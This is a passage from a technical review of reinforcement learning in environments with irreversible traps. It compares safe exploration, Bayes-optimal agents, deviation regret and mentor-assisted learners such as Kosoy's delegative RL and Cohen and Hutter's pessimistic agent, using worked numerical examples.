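It then measures the most uncertain state among those that could help the set grow, and repeats. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer chooses, the learner never visits an unsafe state. After finitely many measurements, it has also found every state that measurements of accuracy $\varepsilon$ could show to be safe, reachable and possible to return from.

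In a test on a smaller piece of Martian terrain with a crater, SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area and stayed out of the crater. A variant that checked the slopes but not whether it could return never attempted a dangerous climb, but soon got stuck. A variant that checked whether it could return but ignored the slopes drove over the crater's edge. The experiments used narrower error margins than the theorem requires, intended to provide safety at each iteration rather than over the whole run.

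### What the safe set leaves out

Safe exploration can miss areas that are safe. In the example with $h = 2$ and $L = 1$, suppose the robot moves in steps of one metre and comes to a wide plain where the safety value is 2.5 everywhere. From a state with a value of 2.5, it can conclude only that the next state has a value of at least 1.5, which is below the threshold. It therefore gets no further than the first metre of the plain, however accurate its measurements are, and never finds what lies beyond.

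Requiring a way back also rules out some one-way doors that the robot should go through. If the kitchen gives a reward of 0.9 per step and a one-way door leads to a room that gives 1, the robot loses 0.1 on every step by staying, so its regret grows linearly even if it knows the room's reward. SafeMDP is not designed to maximise reward, so its theorem does not bound regret.

In heaven and hell, the method cannot start, because neither action can be undone and the learner has no safe state to stay in. If the learner also has a safe action, it will take that action forever, and if the risky action was the good one, it will incur the linear regret calculated earlier.

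### Weighing traps by a prior

A Bayes-optimal agent will go through a one-way door if the odds are good enough. Suppose the sealed cellar gives 1 per step with probability $q$ and 0 otherwise, while the kitchen gives 0.9. Entering yields $q$ per step on average, so the agent enters if $q$ is above 0.9. A learner that requires a way back never enters. An asymptotically optimal learner, as explained earlier, eventually enters whatever the value of $q$. The table gives the expected regret per step over a long run.

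| Probability that the cellar is good | Never enters | Bayes-optimal | Enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.045 | 0.045 |

The agent will also give up reward to gather evidence if it is patient enough. Suppose $q$ is 0.5, and looking through a cellar window for ten steps without reward would show whether the cellar is safe, after which the agent can expect 0.95 per step. With $\gamma = 0.999$, looking is worth 0.94, so the agent looks. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it is worth 0.86, less than staying in the kitchen, so the agent stays and never finds out. Nobody has to tell the agent which states are safe or that it should look before entering.

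No other policy has a higher expected reward than this agent's, given what the designer knew. Since no learner can succeed in both environments, it seems unreasonable to demand more. But the agent is best only on average over its prior. With $q = 0.95$, if the cellar turns out to be empty, the agent loses 0.9 on every step after entering.

The average is only as reliable as the prior used to compute it. If half of all such cellars are empty but the designer sets $q$ to 0.95, the agent enters and loses 0.4 per step on average compared with staying. A prior can also be too pessimistic, and a dogmatic prior can keep the agent from ever discovering its mistake.

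### Judging the learner by the situations it meets

A learner that cannot avoid every trap can be judged by a different standard of success. In *Hindsight and Sequential Rationality of Correlated Play*, Morrill, Sarfati and colleagues (2020) developed one for games that a learner plays repeatedly against unknown opponents. They consider deviations, which are systematic changes to the learner's strategy. For instance, a driver who follows recommended routes might ignore the recommendations from a certain part of the city onwards, or at one intersection only. A learner is hindsight rational for a set of deviations if, for each deviation in the set, its average regret for not having made that change goes to zero.

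Each round of a repeated game starts from the beginning. Bowling and Elelimy (2025) extended the idea to a single endless run, in an earlier paper with the same title as the one by Elelimy and colleagues. Every history effectively leaves the agent in a new environment, and they propose judging the agent by how well it acts in each environment it actually encounters.

At step $t$, let $G_t$ be the discounted reward the agent can expect over the next $H$ steps if it carries on as it is. Let $G_t^{\varphi}$ be the reward it could expect from the same history if it applied deviation $\varphi$ from then on. The deviation regret is

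$$\rho_T(\varphi) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(G_t^{\varphi} - G_t\bigr).$$

A simple deviation is to switch to some fixed policy. The agent meets the standard if $\rho_T(\varphi)$ goes to zero for every deviation $\varphi$ in the chosen set. Asymptotic optimality also starts from the agent's own history, but compares the agent with the best of all policies.

Elelimy and colleagues propose this measure for continual reinforcement learning, where the best agents never stop learning. They argue that a high average reward in an environment with traps may only show that the agent was lucky in where it ended up. Behdin and colleagues recommend deviation regret for a similar reason, since failures and shutdowns can split a real environment into parts with no way between them. Elelimy and colleagues go further and consider ergodicity assumptions contrary to the goals of continual learning. *Ergodic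 Risk Measures* (2025) shows that an agent can be a continual learner under such assumptions, so the better objection to the assumptions is that they are often false.

The measure can show whether a poor result is the learner's fault. Elelimy and colleagues removed the resets from Swimmer, a standard simulated task, and trained ten agents with PPO for 50 million steps. All ten learned for a while, but all had failed by step 20 million. The researchers then tested policies that the same agents had used earlier in training, starting from the histories the failing agents had reached. The best of these policies almost always received more reward than the failing agents, so the agents were not in a trap and could have done better by acting differently.

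### A perfect score in a trap

Now suppose a robot enters the sealed cellar at step $k$. From then on every policy earns 0, so every later term of the deviation regret is zero. The first $k$ terms start from histories in which the robot could still have stayed in the kitchen, and each is at most $0.9H$. Therefore

$$\rho_T(\varphi) \le \frac{0.9\,kH}{T},$$

which goes to zero as the run gets longer. If the robot enters on its first step and $H$ is 1,000, the deviation regret after a million steps is at most 0.0009, although the robot has lost 0.9 on every step. A robot in the kitchen that wastes one step in a hundred has a worse score. Elelimy and colleagues accept that their measure cannot rank agents in this way, because the two robots face different situations.

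Elelimy and colleagues defend the measure with an example in which going left leads to endless games of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always plays rock, and going right leads to endless games of Go against a strong opponent. The agent chooses without knowing anything about either path. An agent that happens to go left would earn more total reward than one that goes right and learns to win most of its games of Go. They see little sense in judging agents by one uninformed decision.

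This is a good defence if the decision was uninformed, but the measure gives the same result for an informed one. If a robot reads a warning on the cellar door and enters anyway, its deviation regret also goes to zero.

Elelimy and colleagues consider the objection that their measure might encourage an agent to go where it can no longer learn. They reply that $H$ can grow during the run, but more slowly than the run's length, so that the agent eventually detects that it should leave. This works if there is an exit. If $H$ grows like $\sqrt t$ and the exit is 1,000 steps away, the horizon reaches it at about step one million. But the bound for the sealed cellar still goes to zero, because $H/T$ does. Elelimy and colleagues answer that the agent is doing the best it can in its world if no deviation would help.

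Another of their examples shows how much deviation regret depends on the discount. An agent receives a reward of 2 per step in one state and 1 per step in another, and a reward of $-10$ on any step when it switches between them. Switching to the better state is worthwhile only if $\gamma$ is above $11/12$, although without discounting the agent would make up the loss after 11 steps there. With a smaller discount factor, such as $\gamma = 1/2$, an agent in the worse state should stay there, and it has no deviation regret for doing so, even if it got there by a mistake that it could easily undo.

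Like asymptotic optimality, the standard can require the agent to enter a trap. Suppose the deviations include going into the cellar and staying there. A robot that has to meet the standard whether the cellar gives a reward of 1 or 0 must eventually go in.

Estimating deviation regret from experience carries a similar danger. The theorem of Elelimy and colleagues assumes that the agent takes every action with at least some fixed positive probability at every step. An agent that explores this way will almost surely take any fatal action that stays available.

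### What someone has to supply in advance

| Remedy | What the designer must supply | Protection against traps in a single run |
|---|---|---|
| Resets | a way to restore the environment, or a copy with the same traps | only what the learner found out in earlier episodes |
| Safe exploration | a safe start, knowledge of how actions move the learner, and a belief or smoothness bound that reveals danger in advance | avoids them with high probability |
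| Bayes-optimality | a prior over all the environments | takes risks that are worthwhile under the prior |
| Deviation regret | a set of deviations and a horizon | none |

This protection depends on the designer's knowledge being correct. In the safe exploration example, where $L$ is assumed to be 1, a measured value of 3.5, accurate to within 0.5, is enough to classify a state one metre away as safe. If $L$ is actually 3, that state may have a value of only 0.5, well below the threshold of 2, but the robot will still classify it as safe and drive there.

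Deviation regret requires almost no knowledge of the environment, but it does not protect the learner from traps. The other remedies require the designer to foresee what the learner will need to know about traps. A mentor can instead supply this knowledge during the run, when the learner reaches a situation it does not recognise.

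## Asking a mentor for help

In the heaven and hell example, the learner sees no evidence about which way is right until it has gone one way. If a mentor knows the answer, the learner can ask, see which action the mentor takes, and so learn something about an irreversible action without trying it. This removes only one of the five premises of the impossibility argument.

With two environments and a reliable mentor, the agent needs to ask only one question. The problem gets harder when the mentor often acts badly, when there are too many situations to ask about each one, or when the environment depends on the whole history.

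### Delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy proves a regret bound for a single run in a finite MDP that may contain traps. The learner knows the reward of each state and has a list of $N$ hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes how the environment responds to actions and how the mentor (Kosoy's term is "advisor") behaves in every state. At each step the learner either acts or delegates, in which case the mentor acts and the learner sees the action.

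Kosoy calls a mentor $\epsilon$-sane if two conditions hold in every state:

1. The mentor never takes an action that risks a trap, by the test described earlier.
2. With probability greater than $\epsilon$, the mentor takes an action that is optimal for a sufficiently patient agent.

Such a mentor can still choose poorly. In a bandit no action risks a trap, so even a mentor who chooses at random is sane if $\epsilon$ is small enough. A learner that always delegated to this mentor would have linear regret. The learner therefore relies on the mentor to find out which actions are safe, but must work out for itself which of those are good.

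The algorithm is a version of Thompson sampling with a rule for when to delegate:

1. At the start of each interval of $T$ steps, the learner draws a hypothesis according to its current beliefs and plans to follow the optimal policy for it.
2. Before each action, it goes through the hypotheses still on its list. If the mentor would never take this action under one of them, the learner delegates. Otherwise it acts.
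3. After each step it updates its beliefs and removes every hypothesis whose probability has dropped below a threshold $\eta$.

The rule works because the mentor never risks a trap. If the true hypothesis is on the list, any action the mentor would sometimes take under every hypothesis on the list is safe.

The robot in the earlier kitchen example earns 0.9 per step and does not know whether the sealed cellar gives 1 or 0. If the cellar gives 0, a sane mentor never enters it. If it gives 1, we assume the mentor enters with probability 0.1 at each opportunity. Whenever the robot samples the hypothesis that the cellar is good, it wants to go in, but it delegates to the mentor because the mentor would never go in if the other hypothesis were true. Each time the mentor stays in the kitchen, the odds that the cellar is good fall by 10%. Starting from even odds, the probability that the cellar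 is good drops below 0.01 after 44 delegations, and the robot then stays in the kitchen permanently. If the cellar is good, there is about a 1% chance that the mentor stays out all 44 times and the robot misses the higher reward.

Every delegation teaches the learner something. Kosoy shows that the expected gain in information is at least of order $\eta\epsilon$, and a learner with $N$ equally likely hypotheses has only $\ln N$ to gain, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order $\ln N/(\eta\epsilon)$. Averaged over the hypotheses, the regret in discounted value is at most a constant times

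$$N\eta + \bar t/T + \sqrt{u/\eta} + (A + 1/\epsilon)\,u/\eta^2,$$

where $u$ stands for $(1-\gamma)\,T\ln N$, $A$ is the number of actions and $\bar t$ is the average over the hypotheses of the rate, introduced earlier, that measures how much a nonfatal error can lose. The first term covers the risk that the learner removes the true hypothesis, after which the safety check means nothing. The second is the loss from changing plans at the end of each interval, the third comes from following wrong hypotheses, and the fourth from delegating to a mentor who may act suboptimally.

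All four terms shrink at the same rate if $\eta$ is proportional to $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ and $T$ to $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. The regret is then of order $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ in discounted value, or $(1-\gamma)^{-3/4}$ in total reward. With $\gamma = 0.999999$, discounting spreads the weight over roughly a million steps. If we ignore constants, the learner delegates about 32 times and loses about 32,000 units of reward, or 3%.

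However, the bound grows like $N^{3/2}$ if the guarantee must hold under each hypothesis separately. With ten hypotheses, two actions, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\bar t = 10$, the bound is vacuous until $1/(1-\gamma)$ exceeds about 300 million, even if we set the theorem's unspecified constant to 1.

Kosoy (2017) published an earlier version of the result in a forum post, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*. Michael Cohen commented that the theorem seemed to apply only to ergodic MDPs, because one of the proofs assumes that the learner can reach every state from the start. But this assumption only excludes states that can never occur. The robot can reach the sealed cellar from the kitchen, so the cellar stays in the MDP, and the assumption doesn't require that the robot can get out again.

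### A risk that shrinks with the horizon

The learner may remove the true hypothesis by bad luck and then fall into a trap. In the discussion of another of Kosoy's posts, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a reader raised a general objection to guarantees of this kind, that regret must be linear if the probability of falling into a trap is positive.

Kosoy replied that this is true of a fixed policy. If a policy enters a trap with probability $p > 0$, its regret over $t$ steps is at least of order $pt$. But the theorem concerns a family of policies, one for each time scale $t$. The probability $p(t)$ of a trap can be positive for every policy in the family and still go to zero as $t$ grows, in which case $p(t)\,t$ grows more slowly than $t$.

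Suppose the designer accepts a $t^{-1/4}$ chance of disaster for a policy built to run for $t$ steps. A policy built for 10,000 steps then has a 10% chance of disaster, and one built for 100 million steps has a 1% chance. The expected loss rises from about 1,000 to about a million units of reward, but falls from 10% to 1% of the total. The learner with the longer horizon achieves the lower risk by asking the mentor more questions before it relies on its conclusions.

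This is a legitimate definition of learning, but the policy is not "anytime", as Kosoy puts it, meaning that its parameters depend on the discount. If somebody builds a learner for 10,000 steps and then runs it for 100 million, the theorem no longer limits the loss to a small share of the reward.

### Asking in unfamiliar situations

Kosoy's learner needs a finite list of hypotheses about a finite MDP. Plaut and colleagues describe one other regret bound, by Maillard and colleagues (2019), for multichain MDPs where the learner has outside help. It also requires finitely many states and depends on a parameter of the particular environment. Plaut and colleagues say that both bounds grow linearly with the number of states, although Kosoy's formula contains the number of hypotheses instead. Their more basic objection is that a learner with enough time can ask about every state if there are finitely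 many, whereas a learner in the real world will probably never see exactly the same state twice.

They therefore allow infinitely many states, each described by $n$ numbers. The mentor follows a fixed policy $\pi^m$, which may be suboptimal. The learner never sees rewards and learns only from the mentor's answers, so it needs some way to apply an answer to new states. The assumption that makes this possible is local generalization. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe when taking action $a$ in state $s$. Then for any two states $s$ and $s'$,

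$$\bigl|\mu(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\bigr| \le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert.$$

Both terms concern the same state $s$, but the first uses the mentor's action for $s$ and the second uses the action the mentor would take in $s'$. If $L$ is 0.2 per metre, copying what the mentor did ten centimetres away adds at most 2 percentage points to a robot's risk of catastrophe. Without local generalization, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even if the mentor's policy comes from a simple class.

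At each step, a default algorithm predicts the mentor's action. The learner then looks for a state within distance $\varepsilon$ of the current one where it has already asked for help and the mentor took the predicted action. If it finds one, it takes that action; otherwise, it asks the mentor and copies the mentor's action. It also occasionally asks at random so that the default algorithm can learn.

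A low average risk per step can still add up to a high total risk, so Plaut and colleagues require the total added risk over a run of $T$ steps to go to zero as $T$ grows. Their learner, like Kosoy's, achieves this by adjusting its parameters to $T$.

### Three reductions

The proof starts from a standard prediction problem and turns it into reinforcement learning in three steps.

1. **From all answers to some.** Suppose first that a learner predicts the mentor's action at every step and always sees the right answer afterwards. If the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of complexity $d$, standard algorithms make only about $d\log T$ mistakes. Plaut and colleagues reveal each answer only with probability $k/T$, so that the learner sees about $k$ of them. This multiplies the number of mistakes by at most $T/k$.
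2. **From few mistakes to little risk.** The rule about unfamiliar states ensures that each remaining mistake adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the risk. With $R$ mistakes, the total is at most $L\varepsilon R$. The rule also requires more questions, in a number of order $1/\varepsilon^n$, because the learner has to cover the region it visits with states it has asked about.
3. **From little risk to high reward.** The last step does not change the algorithm. Any learner guaranteed to keep the total added risk below some bound, in every problem of this kind, has a regret of at most $T+1$ times that bound in a multichain MDP.

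The third step rests on a way of splitting regret. Let $s_t$ and $a_t$ be the learner's states and actions, and let $s_t^m$ be the states the mentor would have visited alone from the same start. Then the regret is

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[r(s_t^m,\pi^m(s_t^m)) - r(s_t,\pi^m(s_t))\bigr]}_{\text{state-based}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[r(s_t,\pi^m(s_t)) - r(s_t,a_t)\bigr]}_{\text{action-based}}.$$

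State-based regret measures how much worse the learner's states are than the mentor's, and action-based regret measures how much worse the learner acts than the mentor would in the same states. If the learner goes to hell and the mentor goes to heaven, action-based regret stops growing after the first step, because the mentor would earn nothing in hell either, and all the later loss is state-based. Standards that depend only on the learner's own history, such as asymptotic optimality, don't count this state-based loss.

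To bound the state-based regret, Plaut and colleagues also assume local generalization for the transition probabilities. A mistake in a familiar state then changes the probability of any set of next states by at most $L\varepsilon$. The change may be permanent, but it can affect at most $T$ later rewards, so the state-based regret is at most $T$ times the sum of these changes.

### What the bound amounts to

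Small values of $\varepsilon$ make each mistake less harmful but require more questions. Plaut and colleagues set $\varepsilon = T^{-1/(n+1)}$ and $k = T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. In their final theorem, both the regret and the number of questions are then of order

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)},$$

up to factors that depend on $L$, $d$, $\log T$, the size of the region the learner visits and how unpredictable its states are. Both are sublinear, so the learner gradually stops needing the mentor and its average reward approaches the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues know of no earlier such guarantee for multichain MDPs with infinitely many states.

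With $n = 1$, $L = 1$ and a run of a million steps, and ignoring the other factors, the learner asks about 32,000 questions at random and about 1,000 more because a state is unfamiliar. The default algorithm makes about 32 mistakes that the learner acts on, each shifting the probabilities of what happens next by at most 0.001. Together, the mistakes can shift these probabilities by about 0.03, which can lose about 32,000 units of reward over the million steps.

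More dimensions make the result much weaker:

| Dimensions $n$ | Threshold $\varepsilon$ for a million steps | Questions in a million steps | Run length at which the learner asks on one step in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 32,000 | $10^4$ |
| 2 | 0.01 | 100,000 | $10^6$ |
| 5 | 0.1 | 316,000 | $10^{12}$ |
| 10 | 0.28 | 530,000 | $10^{22}$ |

Even this is optimistic, because the regret bound also contains the factor $d\log T$. With $d = L = 1$ and ten dimensions, the bound falls below $T$ only after about $10^{44}$ steps. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" when $n$ is large and say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They expect that a set of recorded examples supplied at the start could improve the bounds considerably, since the learner would no longer have to cover the whole space with questions. Traps do not seem to be the reason for the poor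 rate, because, as Plaut and colleagues point out, Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for infinite-state MDPs in which every mistake is recoverable.

The learner also has to know $T$ in advance. Plaut and colleagues suggest the usual remedy of restarting the algorithm with a run length that doubles each time. But for $n = 1$ the bound on the added risk falls by only about 16% from one restart to the next, so the bounds for all the restarts add up to roughly six times the first one. This total is small if the first run is long, but it does not go to zero, and by Kosoy's argument a fixed probability of permanent damage is enough to make regret linear. The doubling trick therefore seems to fail where mistakes are irreversible.

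### Pessimism in general environments

Neither of these theorems covers an environment that depends on the whole history. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that works in general environments. The agent has a countable class of possible environments and a countable class of possible mentor policies, and the only assumption is that each class contains the true one.

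The agent ranks the environments by posterior weight and keeps the most probable ones until they cover more than a share $\beta$ of its belief. It then picks the policy with the best worst case among them:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi(h),$$

where $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the set of environments it has kept. Suppose the robot in the kitchen thinks the cellar is good with probability 0.7. With $\beta = 0.5$ it considers only this possibility and goes in. With $\beta = 0.95$ it considers both, and since entering might leave it with nothing, it stays.

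A pessimistic agent explores little, so it relies on the mentor to show it better options. At each step it samples one environment and one mentor policy from its beliefs and calculates the value that policy would get in that environment. The agent lets the mentor act if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero. In the heaven and hell example, a sufficiently pessimistic agent that considers both environments plausible gives both actions a worst-case value of zero, so it asks the mentor for help.

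Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's policy eventually nearly matches or exceeds that of the mentor's, while the probability of asking goes to zero. This guarantee compares the two policies from the agent's own history, so an agent already in hell would satisfy it. A separate theorem covers irreversible events. For a suitable class of environments and a high enough $\beta$, only the mentor will ever cause an event that has not happened before, with a probability as close to 1 as the designer wants. The designer does not have to specify which events would be bad, as long as a computation of limited complexity could recognise them.

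This guarantee differs from a regret bound. It protects the agent from new kinds of disaster but gives no rate for learning or asking. An agent that avoids every unprecedented event may also miss good ones. The agent is also an idealisation, since computing its beliefs is intractable in general.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an agent that has no rewards and only tries to act as a human demonstrator would. The agent keeps the most plausible models of the demonstrator and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. The rest of the time, it asks the demonstrator. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the agent takes the first with probability 0.7, takes the second with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.2. As long as the true model is among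 those it considers, the agent never takes an action on its own that the demonstrator would never take.

If an event would be unlikely over a complete run with the demonstrator acting throughout, the main theorem puts an upper limit on its probability over a complete run with the imitator acting. The theorem requires no resets and allows the environment to depend on the past in any way. In a simulated travel agency where dissatisfied clients leave for good, the imitator started with about half a million possible models. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked the demonstrator for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. About three eighths of the steps required a recommendation, so the demonstrator had to make roughly 4% of the recommendations.

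### Sublinear regret when everything depends on the past

In the 2017 post, Kosoy expects the theory of this learner to extend well beyond finite MDPs, but not to arbitrary environments, where many small losses can add up to a large one before anyone sees a reward.

Suppose a robot spends some time pressing button $a$ or button $b$, then presses a third button to commit itself. The correct button is $a$ in one environment and $b$ in the other. After committing, the robot receives a reward of 1 at each step with probability equal to the share of its earlier presses that were correct. This lasts for as many steps as the first phase did, and after that it receives nothing. A single wrong press loses about one unit of reward, so it is not a trap. A mentor can therefore choose between $a$ and $b$ by flipping a coin and still meet the spirit of both of Kosoy's conditions.

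The robot learns nothing by asking this mentor, and the rewards arrive too late to help. In a run of $m$ steps, a robot that knew the right button could earn $m/2$ in either environment. A robot that doesn't know can earn at most $m/2$ in total across the two environments, so its regret is at least $m/4$ in one of them.

*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* avoids this problem by assuming more about the mentor. It allows any countable class of general environments, and the learner does not see the rewards. But the mentor's most likely action must always be optimal. An action that lowers the discounted value by $x$ can be at most $e^{-\beta x}$ times as likely as the most likely action, where $\beta$ must grow faster than $t^{2/3}$ for a learner with time scale $t$.

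For $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, $t^{2/3}$ is 10,000. A wrong press in the example lowers the value by about one millionth, so the mentor has to prefer the right button by only about 1%. Detecting a preference that small takes on the order of 10,000 questions, which is about the number of times Kosoy's learner delegates. But for a trap, such as an action that leads from heaven to hell, the loss $x$ is 1, and the mentor may take the action with a probability of at most about $e^{-10{,}000}$, which is practically never.

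Under this assumption the learner's loss goes to zero as $t$ grows. Kosoy gives a regret of order $t^{2/3}$, compared with $t^{3/4}$ for the merely sane mentor in finite MDPs. So a mentor can make sublinear regret possible even in fully history-dependent environments with traps. But for an infinite class, the theorem shows only that the learner eventually succeeds, with no common rate across the class.

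To apply Plaut and colleagues' theorem to general environments, someone has to find a description of the situation that leaves out harmless differences. Treating the whole history as the state isn't enough, because the history records which action the learner took, so two different actions always lead to different states. Local generalization then holds only if the mentor never gives different answers in situations closer together than $1/L$.

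### How good the mentor has to be

Kosoy concedes that the conditions on the mentor are unrealistic for humans, because they assume the mentor can already avoid every catastrophe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported the work, announced it in *New paper* (2019). The announcement mentions a variant in which the learner averts catastrophes that the mentor could not avert alone. It also describes an extension in which nobody, including the mentor, tampers with the learner's rewards or advice.

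The mentor may also not know whether the cellar is good. In that case, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* guarantees only that the learner will do about as well as the best policy given the mentor's beliefs, and only if the learner is right about how reliable those beliefs are. Kosoy considers this a reasonable goal, because a designer can at least expect a learner to make the best use of what the designer knows.

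Small errors by the mentor matter more when the learner asks often. Suppose each answer carries a one-in-10,000 risk of disaster. With 32 questions the total risk is about 0.3%, but with 32,000 it is about 96%. Such a disaster would add very little to regret as Plaut and colleagues define it, because a mentor acting alone for a million steps would almost certainly have caused one as well.

The mentor does not have to foresee the consequences of the learner's plans. Cohen and Hutter distinguish between a mentor who acts and one who watches and intervenes. Demonstrations are safer to rely on than supervision, because a person may never happen to take a complicated sequence of actions that ends in disaster, but may fail to recognise that sequence when a machine begins it.

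Plaut and colleagues assume less knowledge of the environment, but their learner must be able to recognise unfamiliar situations. It needs exact distances to the states it has asked about. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and building one is still a major open problem. In the example with $n = 1$, the learner acts on about 32 mistakes. If its detector treats states 0.5 apart as practically identical, each mistake can shift the probabilities by 0.5 instead of 0.001, and the bound becomes meaningless.

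The learner must also be able to observe everything that matters for safety. If a mentor stops at a wet floor but the robot's camera cannot detect water, wet and dry floors are the same state to the robot, so it will treat the wet floor as familiar and drive on.

Finally, low regret against a mentor guarantees only that the learner does about as well as the mentor. Suppose a mentor always stays in the kitchen, where the reward is 0.9 per step, although an ordinary door leads to a room where the reward is 1 and the agent can come back. Plaut and colleagues' learner never sees rewards, so it will copy the mentor and earn 0.1 less per step than the best policy, but have no regret by their definition. Kosoy's learner could do better, but this mentor does not meet Kosoy's second condition, because a mentor who never goes through the door gives the learner no evidence that it is safe.
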